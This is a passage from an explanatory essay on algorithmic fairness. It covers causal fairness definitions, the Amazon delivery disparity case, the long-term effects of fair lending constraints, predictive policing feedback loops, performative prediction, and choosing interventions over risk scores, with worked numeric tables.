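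Evidence often can't show which assumption is true. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out that courts usually can't measure actual reoffending, so they have to assume something about it. But the court with perfect crime records doesn't have that uncertainty, and there "we're all equal" is plainly false as a description of what defendants will do.

Friedler and colleagues offer another interpretation, which can apply even when measurement is perfect. Under this interpretation, the groups may differ now, but the decision-maker should treat them as equal because the difference comes from circumstances outside their control, such as a bad neighbourhood school. They use a single assumption for both interpretations because the mathematics is the same, but the consequences differ. Suppose that each group has 1,000 people and 40% of each would commit a crime,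 but faulty records show 50% and 30%. A court that detained the 400 future offenders in each group would satisfy demographic parity without making a mistake. If the true rates are 50% and 30%, detaining 400 people from each group means releasing at least 100 future offenders from one group and needlessly detaining at least 100 people from the other. Anyone who recommends parity in that case needs a moral argument for accepting those harms.

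The moral argument depends partly on when in life opportunities should be equal. Friedler and colleagues draw on John Roemer's view that people should be held responsible for their effort and choices but not for the circumstances of their birth. A college that rewards what applicants have achieved by 18 may take their records at face value, while one that wants to reward potential at birth, or to act as a social equaliser, has a reason to treat the groups as equal.

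The truth may also lie between the two assumptions because, as Friedler and colleagues recognise, distorted data can exaggerate a real difference. If the recorded gap is 20 points and the true gap is 10, calibrating to the records preserves the distortion, while demographic parity removes the real difference too.

### Causal definitions

A decision-maker who wants to treat some causes of a gap as acceptable and others as unacceptable needs to separate them. Causal definitions of fairness attempt this with a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, a complex historical process shapes both a person's race and their family's socioeconomic status at birth. Race and family status can each affect hiring, either directly or through education. The graph contains three kinds of path between race and hiring:

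| Path | Route | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Race → hiring | An employer rates the same application lower because the applicant is Black |
| Indirect | Race → education → hiring | A school steers a Black pupil away from advanced classes, and the employer wants the qualification |
| Back-door | Race ← history → family status → hiring | Past exclusion left an applicant's family poor, so the applicant could not afford an unpaid internship |

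The back-door path links race to hiring through a common cause, so it is not an effect of the applicant's own race.

The strictest causal definition that Mitchell and colleagues describe requires that each person would receive the same decision whatever their race, which rules out any effect of race through the direct or indirect path. A weaker definition, *no direct effect fairness*, requires the decision to stay the same if a person's race were changed but their education remained as it would have been with their original race. It therefore allows race to affect hiring through education. Other definitions let the user mark each path as acceptable or unacceptable.

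Suppose an employer hires 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants. For simplicity, assume the paths' contributions add up to this 20-point gap, with 5 points from the direct path, 7 from the indirect path and 8 from the back-door path.

| Paths the employer must neutralise | Gap that remains |
|---|---|
| Direct | 15 points |
| Direct and indirect | 8 points |
| Direct, indirect and back-door | 0 points |

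The last row amounts to demographic parity. We can't determine from the graph which row is fair. An employer may reasonably require a degree for a job that uses it, while an applicant may reasonably object that a discriminatory school system kept them from getting one. Mitchell and colleagues see making this judgement explicit as an advantage of causal definitions.

Causal definitions usually allow back-door paths, because these are not effects of race. In the example, the employer could satisfy even the strictest definition and still hire Black applicants at a rate 8 points lower because of inherited poverty. This is a serious limitation for anyone who shares Green's concern about past injustice. Researchers who study health disparities, by contrast, include back-door paths in their definition of a disparity.

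The definitions are also hard to test. Nobody can observe the education that a Black applicant would have had as a white person. An auditor with access to a hiring model can test for a direct effect by changing the recorded race and keeping the other inputs the same. Without that access, the auditor can estimate only an average direct effect, and must assume that the graph includes every background factor that influences both race and education.

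#### What does "had this person been of another race" mean?

Some critics doubt that this question has a definite answer. Mitchell and colleagues contrast two positions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl allows such counterfactuals without specifying how the change would come about. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins use counterfactuals only for well-defined interventions, such as changing the name on a CV to one atypical among Black people.

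The objection matters because a change of race can mean different things, which involve different causal paths. If we change only the race an employer perceives, the applicant's education stays the same. If we change a person's race from birth, their treatment at school may change too. If we also give them a different family history, we change the wealth they were born into, and it is unclear whether we are still describing the same person. An experiment with names on CVs avoids most of these problems, but it measures only how employers respond to the names. The objection is therefore much weaker against a test for direct discrimination than against a claim about how someone's whole life would have gone.

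### Who has to repair an inherited gap?

People who agree that a gap results from past injustice may still disagree about who should pay to close it. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) discusses how Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery in 2016. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in an area with the service, according to a Bloomberg analysis quoted by MIT Technology Review (2016). The analysis compares decision rates, as demographic parity does.

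GeekWire reported that Bloomberg found no evidence that Amazon had used race. A company spokesman said the initial focus was on ZIP codes with many members of Prime, Amazon's subscription service. Amazon's figures on members and costs may have been accurate, but Narayanan suspects they reflected residential segregation, income differences and shopping patterns that grew out of the country's history of racial inequality.

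He considers a purely cost-minimising approach unjust because it perpetuates those inequalities. There are other reasons to hold Amazon responsible. Prime members paid the same $99 a year wherever they lived, and Amazon had promoted the service as a form of digital equality. Amazon was also able to change course. After complaints from politicians and others, it said in May 2016 that it would extend the service to every ZIP code in its 27 same-day cities, according to Fortune's *Amazon Bows To Pressure To Bring Same-Day Deliveries To Poor Areas* (2016).

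One argument for limiting Amazon's duty is that the company did not create residential segregation. Expanding the service also costs money. Same-day parcels could not go through the US postal system, so Amazon needed its own drivers and local couriers, and Prime had already cost it billions, as Brueck (2016) reported. A company that has to serve some areas at a loss may raise its prices or offer the service in fewer cities. The limits of the duty are also hard to define, since poverty and segregation affect almost every market. Unlike Amazon, a government can spread the cost of repair across all taxpayers, and voters can remove it if they disagree with its choices.

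These arguments don't apply equally to every organisation. Amazon charged everyone the same fee and could afford to expand, so it had a stronger duty than a small courier firm that might go out of business if it had to serve the whole city.

Narayanan argues that democratic politics, including public debate outside elections, should determine how much disparity is acceptable, and he proposes no level himself. He points out that someone could devise a fairness definition to support almost any answer. A democratic decision would have more legitimacy than one made by a company's engineers, but it might not help the people who inherited the disadvantage. Narayanan notes that redistributive policies remain broadly unpopular in the United States.

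A later dispute in Washington concerned a narrower duty, to be open with customers. In 2024, the city's attorney general sued Amazon for secretly excluding two ZIP codes, both predominantly Black, from its fastest deliveries. About 48,000 Prime members there paid the same fee as their neighbours but waited much longer, according to the DC Office of the Attorney General in *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8*. The attorney general accused Amazon of deceiving its customers, but accepted that it had "every right to make operational changes" if it did so openly. Amazon replied that it always told customers when to expect their orders, and said it had offered to work with the attorney general to reduce crime in the area, ABC News reported in *Lawsuit*. Amazon settled for $8.25 million in October 2026, according to *Amazon to pay $8.25M to settle DC lawsuit over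 Prime deliveries* (Rajaee, 2026).

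## What happens when decisions change the people being judged?

Gaps between groups come from current decisions as well as past injustice, because these decisions affect future applicants and defendants. A loan improves a borrower's credit record if they repay it and damages it if they default. A fairness metric computed when the decision is made doesn't measure either effect.

### Three assumptions in ordinary evaluations

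Mitchell and colleagues point out that the case for applying one threshold to everybody depends on all three assumptions of standard evaluations: that we can judge decisions separately, symmetrically and simultaneously.

Judging decisions separately requires what statisticians call "no interference", the assumption that a decision about one person doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. This fails if a bank refuses a man a loan and he borrows from his sister, whose chance of repaying her own loan then falls from 90% to 70%. If she defaults, the bank might count his refusal as a correct decision and her loan as an unrelated mistake. The assumption can also fail when several organisations make decisions. Chouldechova and Roth give the example of an advertising auction, which may allocate adverts unfairly even if every bidder bids fairly.

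Equal error rates can be misleading when the same error harms one group more than another. Suppose a lender refuses 20% of creditworthy applicants in each of two groups. If one group mostly wants to pay for education and the other for holiday homes, the first group loses much more, even though the error rates are equal.

Judging decisions *simultaneously* leaves out their effects on people's later behavior. Mitchell and colleagues cite the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, who argues that this omission can make prediction backfire.

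### How accurate targeting can increase crime

Harcourt argues in *Against Prediction* that police who target a high-offending group may increase crime overall. Whether they do depends on how strongly each group responds to policing.

Suppose police make 1,000 searches a year in a town with a majority group of 8,000 people and a minority group of 2,000. At first they search both groups at the same rate, which means 800 majority and 200 minority residents. They then use the groups' offending rates to target their searches, and search 500 people from each group. Majority residents offend more once they notice that the police search them less. Minority residents hardly change their behaviour, perhaps because they have few legal ways to earn money, a possibility that the statistician Cosma Shalizi raises in a review of the book.

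| | Equal search rates | Targeted searches |
|---|---|---|
| Majority offenders | 400 (5%) | 480 (6%) |
| Minority offenders | 200 (10%) | 180 (9%) |
| All offenders | 600 | 660 |
| Offenders found by searches | 60 | 75 |

The searches find 25% more offenders, but the number of offenders rises by 10%. If minority offending had halved to 5% instead, the total would have fallen to 580, and the searches would have found only 55 offenders. In both cases, a police force that judged its targeting by its search success rate would draw the wrong conclusion.

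How often this happens is unknown. Moskos, a criminal justice professor, finds the argument intriguing "but more as theory than as practice". Harcourt acknowledges in *Against Prediction* that records of police searches don't measure how much each group offends or how strongly it responds to policing. The argument also applies only to searching where offending is highest. A police force that knew how people would respond could instead search where searches deter the most crime, which may be elsewhere.

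### When a loan helps the borrower, and when it doesn't

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether fairness constraints actually benefit disadvantaged groups. In their model, a bank lends to people whose credit scores are above a threshold, and each borrower's score then changes. Their simulations add 75 points for repayment and subtract 150 for default. For a borrower with a chance p of repaying, the expected change is:

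75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying therefore loses 15 points on average, and a borrower needs a two-thirds chance to break even. If the bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default, its expected profit is 5p − 4, where p is the chance of repaying, so it breaks even at 80% and lends only to people above that.

Loans to people between these two points would raise their scores on average but lose the bank money. A fairness constraint can help a disadvantaged group by making the bank lend to its members in this range. If the constraint pushes the threshold below two thirds, the borrowers added below that point can expect their scores to fall.

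An invented group A shows how much depends on where the threshold ends up.

| Chance of repaying | Share of group A | Average score change per borrower | Average profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 70% | 20% | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 40% | 20% | −60 | −2 |
| 20% | 40% | −105 | −3 |

In group B, 70% of people have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. With no constraint, the bank lends to 20% of group A and 70% of group B. Group A's average score rises by 10.5 points. This average includes the people the bank refused, whose scores stay the same in this model.

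Under demographic parity, the bank must lend to the same share of each group. It will choose the most profitable share, which depends on the groups' relative sizes. If group B is large, the bank would rather make some bad loans in group A than give up many good ones in group B.

| Size of group B | Lending rate in both groups | Lowest repayment chance among borrowers in A | Average score change in A |
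|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than A | 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 1 to 4 times A | 40% | 70% | +12 |
| 4 to 6 times A | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| More than 6 times A | 70% | 20% | −10.5 |

In every row, group A contains the same people and the bank satisfies demographic parity. Compared with having no constraint, parity makes no difference to group A in the first row and helps it in the second. It leaves A worse off in the third row, where A's average score stagnates, and in the last, where the score falls. Liu and colleagues proved more generally that if lending to group A at the rate the bank would choose for group B would lower A's average score, demographic parity will lower it whenever A is a small enough share of the population.

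Equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, can be safer. If group B were ten times as large as A, equal opportunity would have the bank lend to about 57% of group A, and A's average score would rise by 1.8 points. But Liu and colleagues found no general rule about which constraint is better. Equal opportunity can make the bank lend to fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would with no constraint. This can happen when a few members of that group are almost certain to repay and many are unlikely to, because the bank may then already lend to a larger share of that group's creditworthy members than of the other group's.

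Liu and colleagues also applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When the bank lost four times as much from a default as it gained from a repayment, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When the bank lost ten times as much, it was so cautious that demographic parity no longer lowered their average score. Equal opportunity did not lower it in either case.

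Measurement error can strengthen the case for a constraint. If the bank underestimates how many people in group A would repay, it already lends too little, so a lower threshold is more likely to help. The researchers also propose a more direct approach, in which the bank chooses the threshold that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most, within a limit on lost profit. In the invented example, the bank would lend to 40% of group A, whatever the size of group B. To find that rate, the bank has to know how loans affect borrowers.

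### What if refusal also does damage?

Liu and colleagues assume that refusing a loan leaves a person's score unchanged, though they note that in reality a refused application may lower it slightly. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, use a similar model, but in most of their simulations a refusal lowers the score by 50 points.

This assumption can reverse a conclusion. A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying still loses 15 points on average from a loan, but now loses 50 from a refusal. In the invented example, lending to 70% of group A would lower its average score by 25.5 points, while lending to 20% would lower it by 29.5, so the parity rule that did the most harm in the table is now better for the group than no constraint. A penalty of 50 points is probably too high for a real credit score, but refusal can harm applicants in ways a score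 doesn't measure, such as leaving them unable to afford a training course.

Valdrighi and colleagues also asked whether fairer lending could benefit the lender once applicants return with new scores. They simulated 500,000 applicants based on the same kind of credit data, with a lender that gained 1 from each repayment and lost 5 from each default. On the original data, the lender's most profitable threshold for Black applicants was a score of about 655. But once applicants could reapply, any threshold from 655 down to about 580 could be replaced by a lower one that was better for the lender or for the group it refused most often, and worse for neither. This is because some people just below the original threshold repay their loans and become more profitable customers, while the lender can refuse those who default if they apply again.

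The size of this effect depended on how much repayment raised a score. The corresponding threshold was about 620 when repayment added 37.5 points instead of 75, and about 550 when it added 150. These comparisons begin when applicants return, so they leave out the lender's losses on the first round of extra loans.

The benefit also depended on how the lender pursued fairness. These results are for a lender that tried to reduce the refusal rate of the worst-off group. A lender that instead tried to close the gap between the groups' refusal rates also raised the threshold for white applicants, from about 600 to as high as 700. White applicants made up 88% of the population, and the profit lost on them outweighed the gain from lending to more Black applicants.

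### Patrols that produce their own evidence

A lending decision can change a person's finances, while a policing decision can change police records even if nobody's behaviour changes. After police in the invented town began targeting the minority group, its share of the people caught rose from a third to 60%, while its share of actual offenders fell from a third to 27%. A tool trained on the new records would recommend even more searches of minority residents.

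In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) studied this problem with drug crime in Oakland, California. They used a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived, and found that drug use was fairly even across the city. But two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold predictive policing software, on police records for each day of 2011. The extra patrols it recommended would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would find 20% more crime, the algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the places it had already selected. They argue that such software predicts future policing rather than future crime.

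The study was a simulation and did not involve PredPol's actual predictions, according to The Markup (2021). PredPol said it avoided predicting drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. This precaution is reasonable, but other police records may have similar problems. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that residents' reports also vary between neighbourhoods, and that the loop can begin even with representative records if extra patrols find extra crime. Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020, after an inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*.

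#### Why a small difference can take over

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn that contains balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Each day, the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the matching neighbourhood. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of that colour.

Suppose police divide patrols between two neighbourhoods according to each one's share of recorded crimes, and a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in neighbourhood A and an 11% chance in neighbourhood B. If half the records come from B, about 52% of new records will too, which matches B's share of crime. But once B has 60% of the records, it receives 62% of the new ones, and at 90% it receives 91%. Its share keeps rising until the police patrol only B. If the two crime rates were equal, the patrols would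 settle on a split determined by the initial records and by chance.

The researchers also used estimates of drug use in the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. To match those estimates, police would have sent 57% of patrols to the busier area, but in the urn model, all of them went there.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they also come from places without patrols. If reports and discoveries count equally and both reflect true crime rates, the formula in the paper implies that about 60% of patrols would go to the busier Oakland area, which is close to the correct 57% and much less skewed than the result without reports. However, in simulations with PredPol's algorithm, Ensign and colleagues found that the loop could persist even with many reports.

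As a simple correction, they propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how likely the police were to patrol the area. Suppose police send 900 of 1,000 patrols to area A and 100 to area B, and one patrol in ten discovers a crime in either place. They record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Keeping 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B leaves nine from each, which correctly shows equal crime rates.

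In their simulations, the correction brought patrols close to the right split, but it assumes that patrols discover crime at the true rate everywhere. Chouldechova and Roth point out that the real relationship between crime, policing and arrests is often unknown and hard to infer from data.

### Performative prediction

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues formalised *performative prediction*, in which predictions alter what they predict. Ordinarily, a developer looks for the model with the lowest error on a fixed population. In performative prediction, the population depends on the model, so the developer has to judge each model θ on the population it would create, D(θ).

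One possible goal is *performative stability*, which *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes as a fixed point where predictions are calibrated against the outcomes that result from acting on them. But a stable prediction can still be a bad one. Suppose 10% of borrowers would default at a low interest rate and 30% at a high one. A lender who predicts 10% and therefore charges the low rate is calibrated, but so is a lender who predicts 30% and therefore charges the high rate, even though three times as many borrowers default.

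Now suppose the lender makes the lower prediction for one group and the higher prediction for another. The scores are calibrated within groups, and the base rates differ only because the lender charged the groups different interest rates. An auditor who took those base rates as given would think they justified the lender's predictions, when the predictions caused them. The impossibility results still hold for the resulting data, but the lender could remove the difference in base rates by charging everyone the low interest rate.

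*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can satisfy a demanding form of calibration on the outcomes it influences and still have the highest possible expected error on them. Calibration alone therefore can't establish that a lender or a court has chosen well among the outcomes its decisions could cause.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* argues that institutions should keep responding to a model's effects rather than treat performativity as a technical problem of finding an equilibrium. The interest-rate example supports part of this argument, since a lender who stopped at the first stable prediction might keep charging the high rate. But to do better, the lender still has to estimate what would happen at the low rate.

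Performative effects can also be beneficial. Chouldechova and Roth suggest that if a college lowers its admission standard for a group, the group's average qualifications may rise over time, because more children would grow up with college-educated parents and more students might prepare for college if they could realistically get in. They also warn that the predictions of most such models depend heavily on their assumptions, so the models are more useful for showing that long-term effects matter than for deciding what a college should do.

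### Following a metric over time

*Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of this research, concludes that one-off assessments don't adequately capture long-term unfairness. Repeated measurements can show whether a gap is growing, whether the effect of a correction has faded, and whether base rates have changed since the lender adopted a rule.

A bank that sets its thresholds to lend to 70% of each group will pass a demographic parity test every year, even while group A's credit scores fall. If it tracks only that metric, it won't notice the decline. It also has to track scores, defaults and the number of people in each group who would qualify under the original threshold.

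A metric can also improve because the people being judged have become worse off. In one simulation, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that default lowered a score by 150 points and that nothing could raise it. As the lender approved more Black applicants who were likely to default, their average chance of repaying fell. The lender's accuracy then improved because it could correctly refuse more of them when they returned. Measures based on wrongful refusals can improve in a similar way. If refusal damages people's prospects so badly that some no longer count as creditworthy, the lender will appear to refuse fewer creditworthy people.

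To say that a decision rule caused a change, we need to know what would have happened without it. Suppose group A's average score falls by 10 points in the year after a bank adopts demographic parity, while the scores of similar applicants at other banks fall by 8. The rule might then account for only 2 points of the decline. This comparison assumes that:

- both sets of applicants would otherwise have followed the same trend
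- the rule did not affect applicants at the other banks
- the same kinds of people kept applying, since a more generous bank may attract riskier applicants and see its average fall without harming anyone.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the use of a predictive model as a causal intervention. It studies cases where a model affects outcomes only through the prediction each person receives, and doesn't change the characteristics the prediction is based on. These conditions could fit a lender who uses a score to set an interest rate, at least for the current loan. They don't fit the model of Liu and colleagues, where a loan changes the score the bank will use next time.

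Even when those assumptions hold, a lender needs to compare similar people who received different predictions or decisions. If everyone with the same file always pays the same interest rate, the lender can't separate the effect of the rate from the risk the borrower already posed. The lender also doesn't see whether the people it refused would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels.

Liu and colleagues argue that their approach requires less causal knowledge than many causal definitions of fairness. A bank has to know how a loan affects a borrower with a given score, but not how race affects education, income and the other information in the borrower's file. It could learn the loan's effect by varying its threshold slightly between branches and following the credit records of accepted and refused applicants. A court could follow defendants in the same way, but it would have to justify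 jailing some people and releasing others for the sake of the comparison.

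## When does a trade-off call for an intervention rather than a better model?

A court that finds a gap between two groups can adjust its thresholds, look for a better tool, or try to change something outside the tool. Mitchell and colleagues think metrics can show when adjusting predictions is not enough. The court needs an argument with several steps to get from a metric to that conclusion, and the metric supports only some of the steps.

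| Step | What the court can learn from metrics | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The gap matters | How large the gap is | A judgement about what the court owes people |
| No available threshold or model removes it | The error rates at each threshold | A search for better data and models |
| Its cause lies outside the model | Very little | Causal evidence |
| A feasible action would help | A baseline for comparison | Evidence that the action works, and a judgement about its cost |

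A gap in one metric is weak evidence that an intervention is needed, because a court can usually close it by giving each group its own threshold. A conflict that follows from Chouldechova's identity is stronger evidence, because the identity also applies to tools that nobody has built yet. But a better tool might still make the gap small enough for the court to accept.

The court can't tell from its error rates what caused the gap. If the cause is poverty, people might need support, and if it is heavy policing, patrols might need to change. But if the outcome was badly measured, the court needs a better model. For example, the right response to the health algorithm that predicted cost in place of need was a new prediction target.

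The remedy also doesn't have to fix the original cause. A lift to court can help someone who lost their car along with their job, even though it doesn't find them another job. The lift only has to make them more likely to appear, and the court needs causal evidence to know whether it does.

### A better tool or fewer arrests?

In the invented groups of 1,000 defendants, with base rates of 50% and 30%, the original tool's true positive rate and predictive value are both 60%, and the court detains everyone it flags. The court could buy a tool whose flags are correct 90% of the time, or it could pay for support that lowers the first group's base rate to 40%. The table shows the results for that group, assuming that the true positive rate stays at 60% throughout and that the predictive value stays at 60% with support.

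| | Original tool | Better tool | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who would have a new arrest if released | 500 | 500 | 400 |
| People in detention | 500 | 333 | 400 |
| Needless detentions | 200 | 33 | 160 |
| New arrests among people the court releases | 200 | 200 | 160 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 7% | 27% |
| Gap with the 30% group | 23 points | 4 points | 10 points |

The better tool narrows the gap far more than support does, and it spares more people a needless detention. With support, though, 100 fewer people would be arrested again. The case for support therefore depends on wanting less crime as well as fewer mistakes, and on whether the better tool exists. Only about 60% of COMPAS's flags were correct, so 90% may not be achievable. If the court had both the better tool and support, the gap would fall below 2 points.

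The figures for support assume that someone updates the tool to reflect it. To keep both rates at 60%, the tool has to flag 400 people instead of 500. If it goes on flagging the same 500, the result depends on who benefits.

| People whose new arrests the support prevents | True positive rate | Predictive value | False positive rate | Gap with the 30% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people with a flag | 50% | 40% | 50% | 33 points |
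| 60 with a flag and 40 without | 60% | 48% | 43% | 26 points |
| 100 people without a flag | 75% | 60% | 33% | 16 points |

Each of the three rows has 100 fewer new arrests than before, but in two of them the gap in false positive rates is wider. This can happen because when support keeps a flagged person from being arrested again, a flag that would have been correct counts as a false positive. A court that judged its support programme by this gap might cancel it even though it had reduced arrests. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite a related warning from Koepke and Robinson about "zombie predictions", which overestimate risk because they ignore recent reforms.

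The example also offers support to only one group. If support lowered both base rates by 10 points, to 40% and 20%, and the court updated the tool for both groups, the false positive rates would be 27% and 10%. The gap would be 17 points, compared with 10 when only one group gets support, even though the wider programme would prevent twice as many arrests. A court that cared only about the gap would have a reason to withhold support from the second group.

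### Green's two routes

Green recommends an approach he calls *substantive algorithmic fairness*, which looks at what comes before and after a decision as well as the decision itself. He draws on Elizabeth Anderson, Martha Minow and Joseph Fishkin, who have written about similar dilemmas in theories of equality. For example, a college that holds every applicant to the same standard may reproduce inequalities between their schools. If it makes special allowances, it may stigmatise the people it wants to help and still leave them at a disadvantage.

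Green takes two responses from these writers:

- **The relational response** reduces the disparities that feed into a decision. In the college example, this means giving Black pupils better schooling before they apply.
- **The structural response** reduces the harm to people whom the decision goes against. This could mean creating more ways to live comfortably without a degree, so that a rejection matters less.

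For pretrial detention, the relational response includes wider access to education, welfare and affordable housing, which Green expects to reduce crime in disadvantaged communities. It also includes repealing laws that criminalised behaviour to subjugate minorities. The structural response includes detaining fewer people, supporting high-risk defendants, and limiting the damage detention does to job prospects.

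Suppose a flag in the invented court means 30 days in jail. Among people who would not be arrested again, members of the 50% group spend about 7 more days in jail on average than members of the 30% group. Lowering the 50% group's base rate to 40% and updating the tool reduces the difference to about 3 days. Shortening detention from 30 days to 10 instead reduces it to just over 2 days but does not change any false positive rate, so an auditor who tracked only error rates would see no improvement.

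Shorter detention also gives people more time to commit crimes before trial. Green replies that governments can respond to high risk with support instead of jail, and cites evidence that detention increases crime later. A court would have to test whether a particular reform avoids the additional crime before trial.

Both routes can reduce the harm caused by the conflict between separation and sufficiency, which probably matters more to defendants than removing the conflict. The two criteria still conflict with base rates of 40% and 30%, and shorter detention doesn't change that. Green calls these reforms an escape from the impossibility of fairness, but that overstates what they do mathematically.

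He turns the approach into a procedure. Reformers first ask whether the disparities in the data reflect a social hierarchy, such as a racial one, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If the answer to both questions is no, he accepts that ordinary fairness methods are appropriate. Otherwise, reformers choose relational or structural reforms and only then ask whether an algorithm could help. For example, several American states use algorithms to help clear criminal records faster.

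Green acknowledges that people will disagree about the answers, and the procedure doesn't produce a plan. He suggests choosing among reforms with three tests from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright: whether a reform is desirable, whether it would work if adopted, and whether it could win enough support. A fairness metric helps little with any of these tests.

#### Does measuring trade-offs narrow the choice?

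Some researchers think the main benefit of algorithms is clarity. Green quotes Kleinberg and others, who argued in a 2019 paper that algorithms "let us precisely quantify tradeoffs among society's different goals". He objects that this view limits reform to the decision itself. If researchers assume that a court can only release or detain people, choosing between separation and sufficiency looks like the whole problem. Adopting a risk tool may make detention seem like the natural response to high risk and make alternatives harder to achieve.

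Mitchell and colleagues reply that explicit trade-offs expose what people had taken as fixed. This argument works well for base rates, which appear in Chouldechova's formula, so anyone who uses the formula can ask why one group's rate is 50% and the other's is 30%. It works less well for the structural response, because the formula doesn't include the length of detention or any alternative to it. An analyst could therefore measure every trade-off in the formula without considering a 10-day limit on detention.

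However, Mitchell and colleagues advise decision-makers to go beyond the formula by stating their goals, considering action on whole communities as well as individuals, and adding "less harmful and more supportive interventions" to the available options. This is close to Green's advice. His objection applies mainly to analyses that treat the available actions as fixed.

### Finding causes instead of scoring people

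Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018), in *Interventions over Predictions*, argue that the central ethical question about risk assessment is its purpose, not its accuracy or bias. They want courts to use data to find out what drives crime and how to reduce it.

American courts have changed their minds before about the purpose of assessing offenders. In the 1920s, professionals interviewed offenders to plan their rehabilitation. From the 1970s, statistical tools relied on facts such as age and criminal history, which help predict crime but can't be changed by any programme. Later tools also considered problems that a programme might address, such as unemployment and drug use. But developers still chose these factors largely by regression, which finds what is associated with rearrest, not necessarily what causes it.

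Barabas and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example from Prins and Reich. Heavy policing leads to more rearrests and also makes people resent the police. Resentment then predicts rearrest without causing it. These invented figures show how:

| People with a new arrest | Resentful | Not resentful |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed area | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Lightly policed area | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
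| Both areas | 260 of 500 (52%) | 140 of 500 (28%) |

Overall, resentful people are nearly twice as likely as others to have a new arrest. But within each area, resentment makes no difference to the arrest rate, so therapy that removed it would prevent no arrests. A developer could reasonably include resentment to make a score more accurate, but a city that wanted fewer arrests would have to examine its policing.

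If nearly everyone who comes before a court is poor, poverty can't explain why some of them return and others don't. A regression on defendants may therefore show little effect of poverty, even if poverty is one of the main reasons they were in court.

Barabas and colleagues propose using machine learning to suggest possible causes, and then testing interventions in randomised trials. Where a trial is impossible or unethical, they would compare similar people who received different treatment. They cite a survey in which only 16% of the American criminal justice interventions covered had been evaluated in a randomised trial.

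Barabas and colleagues are right that a court can't tell from a risk score what to change. They also argue that machine learning should not be used for prediction, but this argument is weaker. Research into the causes of crime may take years, and a judge has to decide today whether to release someone. Agencies that can't help everyone also need some way to choose whom to help. And trials are better suited to some causes than others. Therapy is easier to assign at random than decades of poverty, so a court that relied only on trials might neglect the social causes that they care about most.

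### Risk is not the same as benefit

When an agency does have help to offer, it often gives priority to the people with the highest risk scores. Liu, Raji and colleagues point out that these may not be the people whom the help would benefit most. They write Y(0) for a person's outcome without an intervention and Y(1) for the outcome with it. If Y = 1 means missing a court date, the two quantities for people with characteristics X are:

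- Risk: E[Y(0) | X], the chance of missing court without help.
- Benefit: E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], the reduction in that chance if they get help.

Suppose a court can pay for 100 rides to court, and there are 100 defendants of each of these kinds:

| Defendants | Missed dates without rides | Missed dates with rides | Missed dates prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a severe personal crisis | 70 | 65 | 5 |
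| Far from court, with no car | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Close to court | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The court prevents 5 missed dates if it gives the rides to the people at highest risk, and 30 if it gives them to the people who live far away. A more accurate risk score wouldn't correct the mistake of choosing by risk, since the risks in the table are already exact.

In practice, the relationship between risk and benefit varies. Liu, Raji and colleagues studied supervised release with electronic monitoring in Cook County, Illinois, which for a time used PSA scores to recommend who should get it. They estimated that supervision reduced missed court dates somewhat more for higher-risk defendants, which fits the county's rule. But the estimated effects were larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black and white Hispanic defendants, so people with the same risk did not benefit equally. Liu,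 Raji and colleagues caution that this analysis isn't enough to base a policy on.

They also discuss a 2003 study by Black and others of an American programme that required unemployed people who were predicted to claim benefits for a long time to attend employment and training services. Black and others improved on earlier predictions of how long people would claim, but found that the predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

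Sometimes predicted risk is enough to decide who should get help. If an intervention reduces everyone's risk to zero, each person's benefit equals their original risk. If it cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion, the people at highest risk still benefit most. Liu, Raji and colleagues suggest that cash payments to prevent homelessness in Los Angeles County may be close to such a case, provided the payments are large enough to work for almost anyone about to lose their home. Benefit is also much harder to estimate than risk, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without help.

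Agencies can have moral reasons to put the worst-off first, even when others would gain more. Liu, Raji and colleagues accept this but want agencies to state those reasons openly instead of presenting the choice as efficient. In the rides example, concern for people in crisis is a better reason to find help that works for them than to give them rides that mostly don't work.

#### Help has its own trade-offs

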